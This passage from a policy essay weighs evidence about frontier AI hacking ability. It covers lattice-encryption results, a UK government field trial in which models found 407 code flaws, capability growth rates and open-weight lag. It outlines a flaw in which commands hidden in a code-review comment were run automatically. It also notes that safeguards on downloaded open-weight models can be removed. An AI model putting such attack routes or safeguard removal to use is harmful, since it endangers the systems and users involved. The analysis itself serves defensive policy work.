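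American security agencies recently avoided this error in a different field. Engadget's *Tech giants advise shift to new encryption methods over impending AI threat* reports that AI models from Anthropic and others have made progress in attacking a form of encryption based on structured lattices, a kind of mathematical grid. Anthropic said the results had no practical consequences for today's security systems, but the National Security Agency still told operators of sensitive networks to speed up their move to encryption that can resist quantum computers. Replacing encryption is slow, so an agency that waits for a practical attack before it starts will be years too late. A White House order from June gives agencies until 2035 to finish.

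The parallel isn't exact. Some of the new encryption methods also rely on structured lattices, so the research alone isn't a good argument for adopting them. The agencies also still regard quantum computers as the greater threat.

### What can field trials add?

Policymakers can sometimes give a caveat less weight if they find evidence from real systems. A common objection to simulated tests is that evaluators built the target, so its weaknesses may differ from those in ordinary software. DSIT and NCSC tried frontier models on code that the British government had published and, in many cases, was using. Teams met weekly for a month with specialists from UK AISI and the NCSC, and each team built its own tools around the models.

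The teams produced 407 findings across nine government organisations and spent £13,000 on tokens, or about £32 per finding. Some findings were already known and had other protections around them. Others were new and critical, including one in a code repository that supports an important digital service. An outsider could hide commands in a comment on a proposed code change, and an automated process would run them. This could have allowed the outsider to steal passwords and tamper with the code. The government fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

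This is good evidence that the models' skill at finding flaws extends to real software. The findings are more impressive because the code had been checked before publication. The code was also public, so an attacker could have run a similar search for a similar price.

The trial doesn't show how many of the flaws people would have found without the models. One team gave the model results from conventional scanning tools, and the published account doesn't compare this approach with the scanners or human experts working alone. It also omits how many of the 407 findings were critical.

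People also did much of the work, deciding how to divide up the task and having experts check anything that mattered. The trial is therefore weak evidence about what a model can do unaided, and it involved no attack on a defended network. In the invented example, the official might raise the chance of getting in from 50% to 90% because of the trial, but would have no reason to change the 40% chance of avoiding the defenders. The probability that the finding carries over would then rise from 20% to 36%. That would make the cheap precaution better value, but it would still be below the 50% threshold for the expensive one.

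Some of the trial's findings weaken the case for halting a single release. The teams found that how people used a model mattered more than which model they chose, and that many models at or near the frontier were about equally good at scanning code. Keeping the newest model off the market would therefore do little to stop attackers from searching public code. It might do more to prevent long unaided attacks, where the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and the Astra models was large.

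The trial also makes the NCSC's advice to patch within hours look harder to follow. The models produced possible findings much faster than people could check them, and departments then had to prioritise and fix the real ones through their normal processes. An organisation that buys an AI scanner but hires nobody to deal with the results may only add to its list of known problems.

A second trial covered cloud services, which Zero Energy lacked. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how the institute's staff spent two weeks using models to look for misconfigurations in their own cloud environment. Neither trial tested whether a model can evade a security team. Testing that would require an organisation to agree to an attack while its own staff were on duty.

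### How quickly does a result go out of date?

The NCSC's cut-off of 2025 for old risk analyses fits how fast the models have improved. ITPro reports that UK AISI once found that the length of hacking task AI could complete was doubling every eight months, and that by February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months. Over a year, the length grows by a factor of about 2.8 with an eight-month doubling time and about 5.3 with a five-month one. UK AISI later found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well ahead of both trends, though it couldn't tell whether they marked the start of a faster trend.

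A model that completes tasks five times as long isn't five times as dangerous, so policymakers can't use these factors to scale up an estimate of losses. The factors do suggest that any statement about what AI cannot yet do needs a date. Before April 2026, no publicly released model had finished The Last Ones. GPT-6 Astra, released five months later, solved the much harder Zero Energy, as CursDeGuvernare points out. A finding that a model can do something stays true for longer, because a model that could break into a network in November can still break into the same network a year later, unless someone has fixed the network's weaknesses.

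Caveats also go out of date. The safeguards on OpenAI's public models are a good reason to doubt that every customer could repeat what the Astra models did on Zero Energy. But UK AISI estimated that the best open-weight model was 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in hacking, with the longer lag on simulated networks like Zero Energy. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026. If a seven-month lag holds, an open-weight model could match it by about April 2027, and anyone who downloads that model could remove its safeguards.
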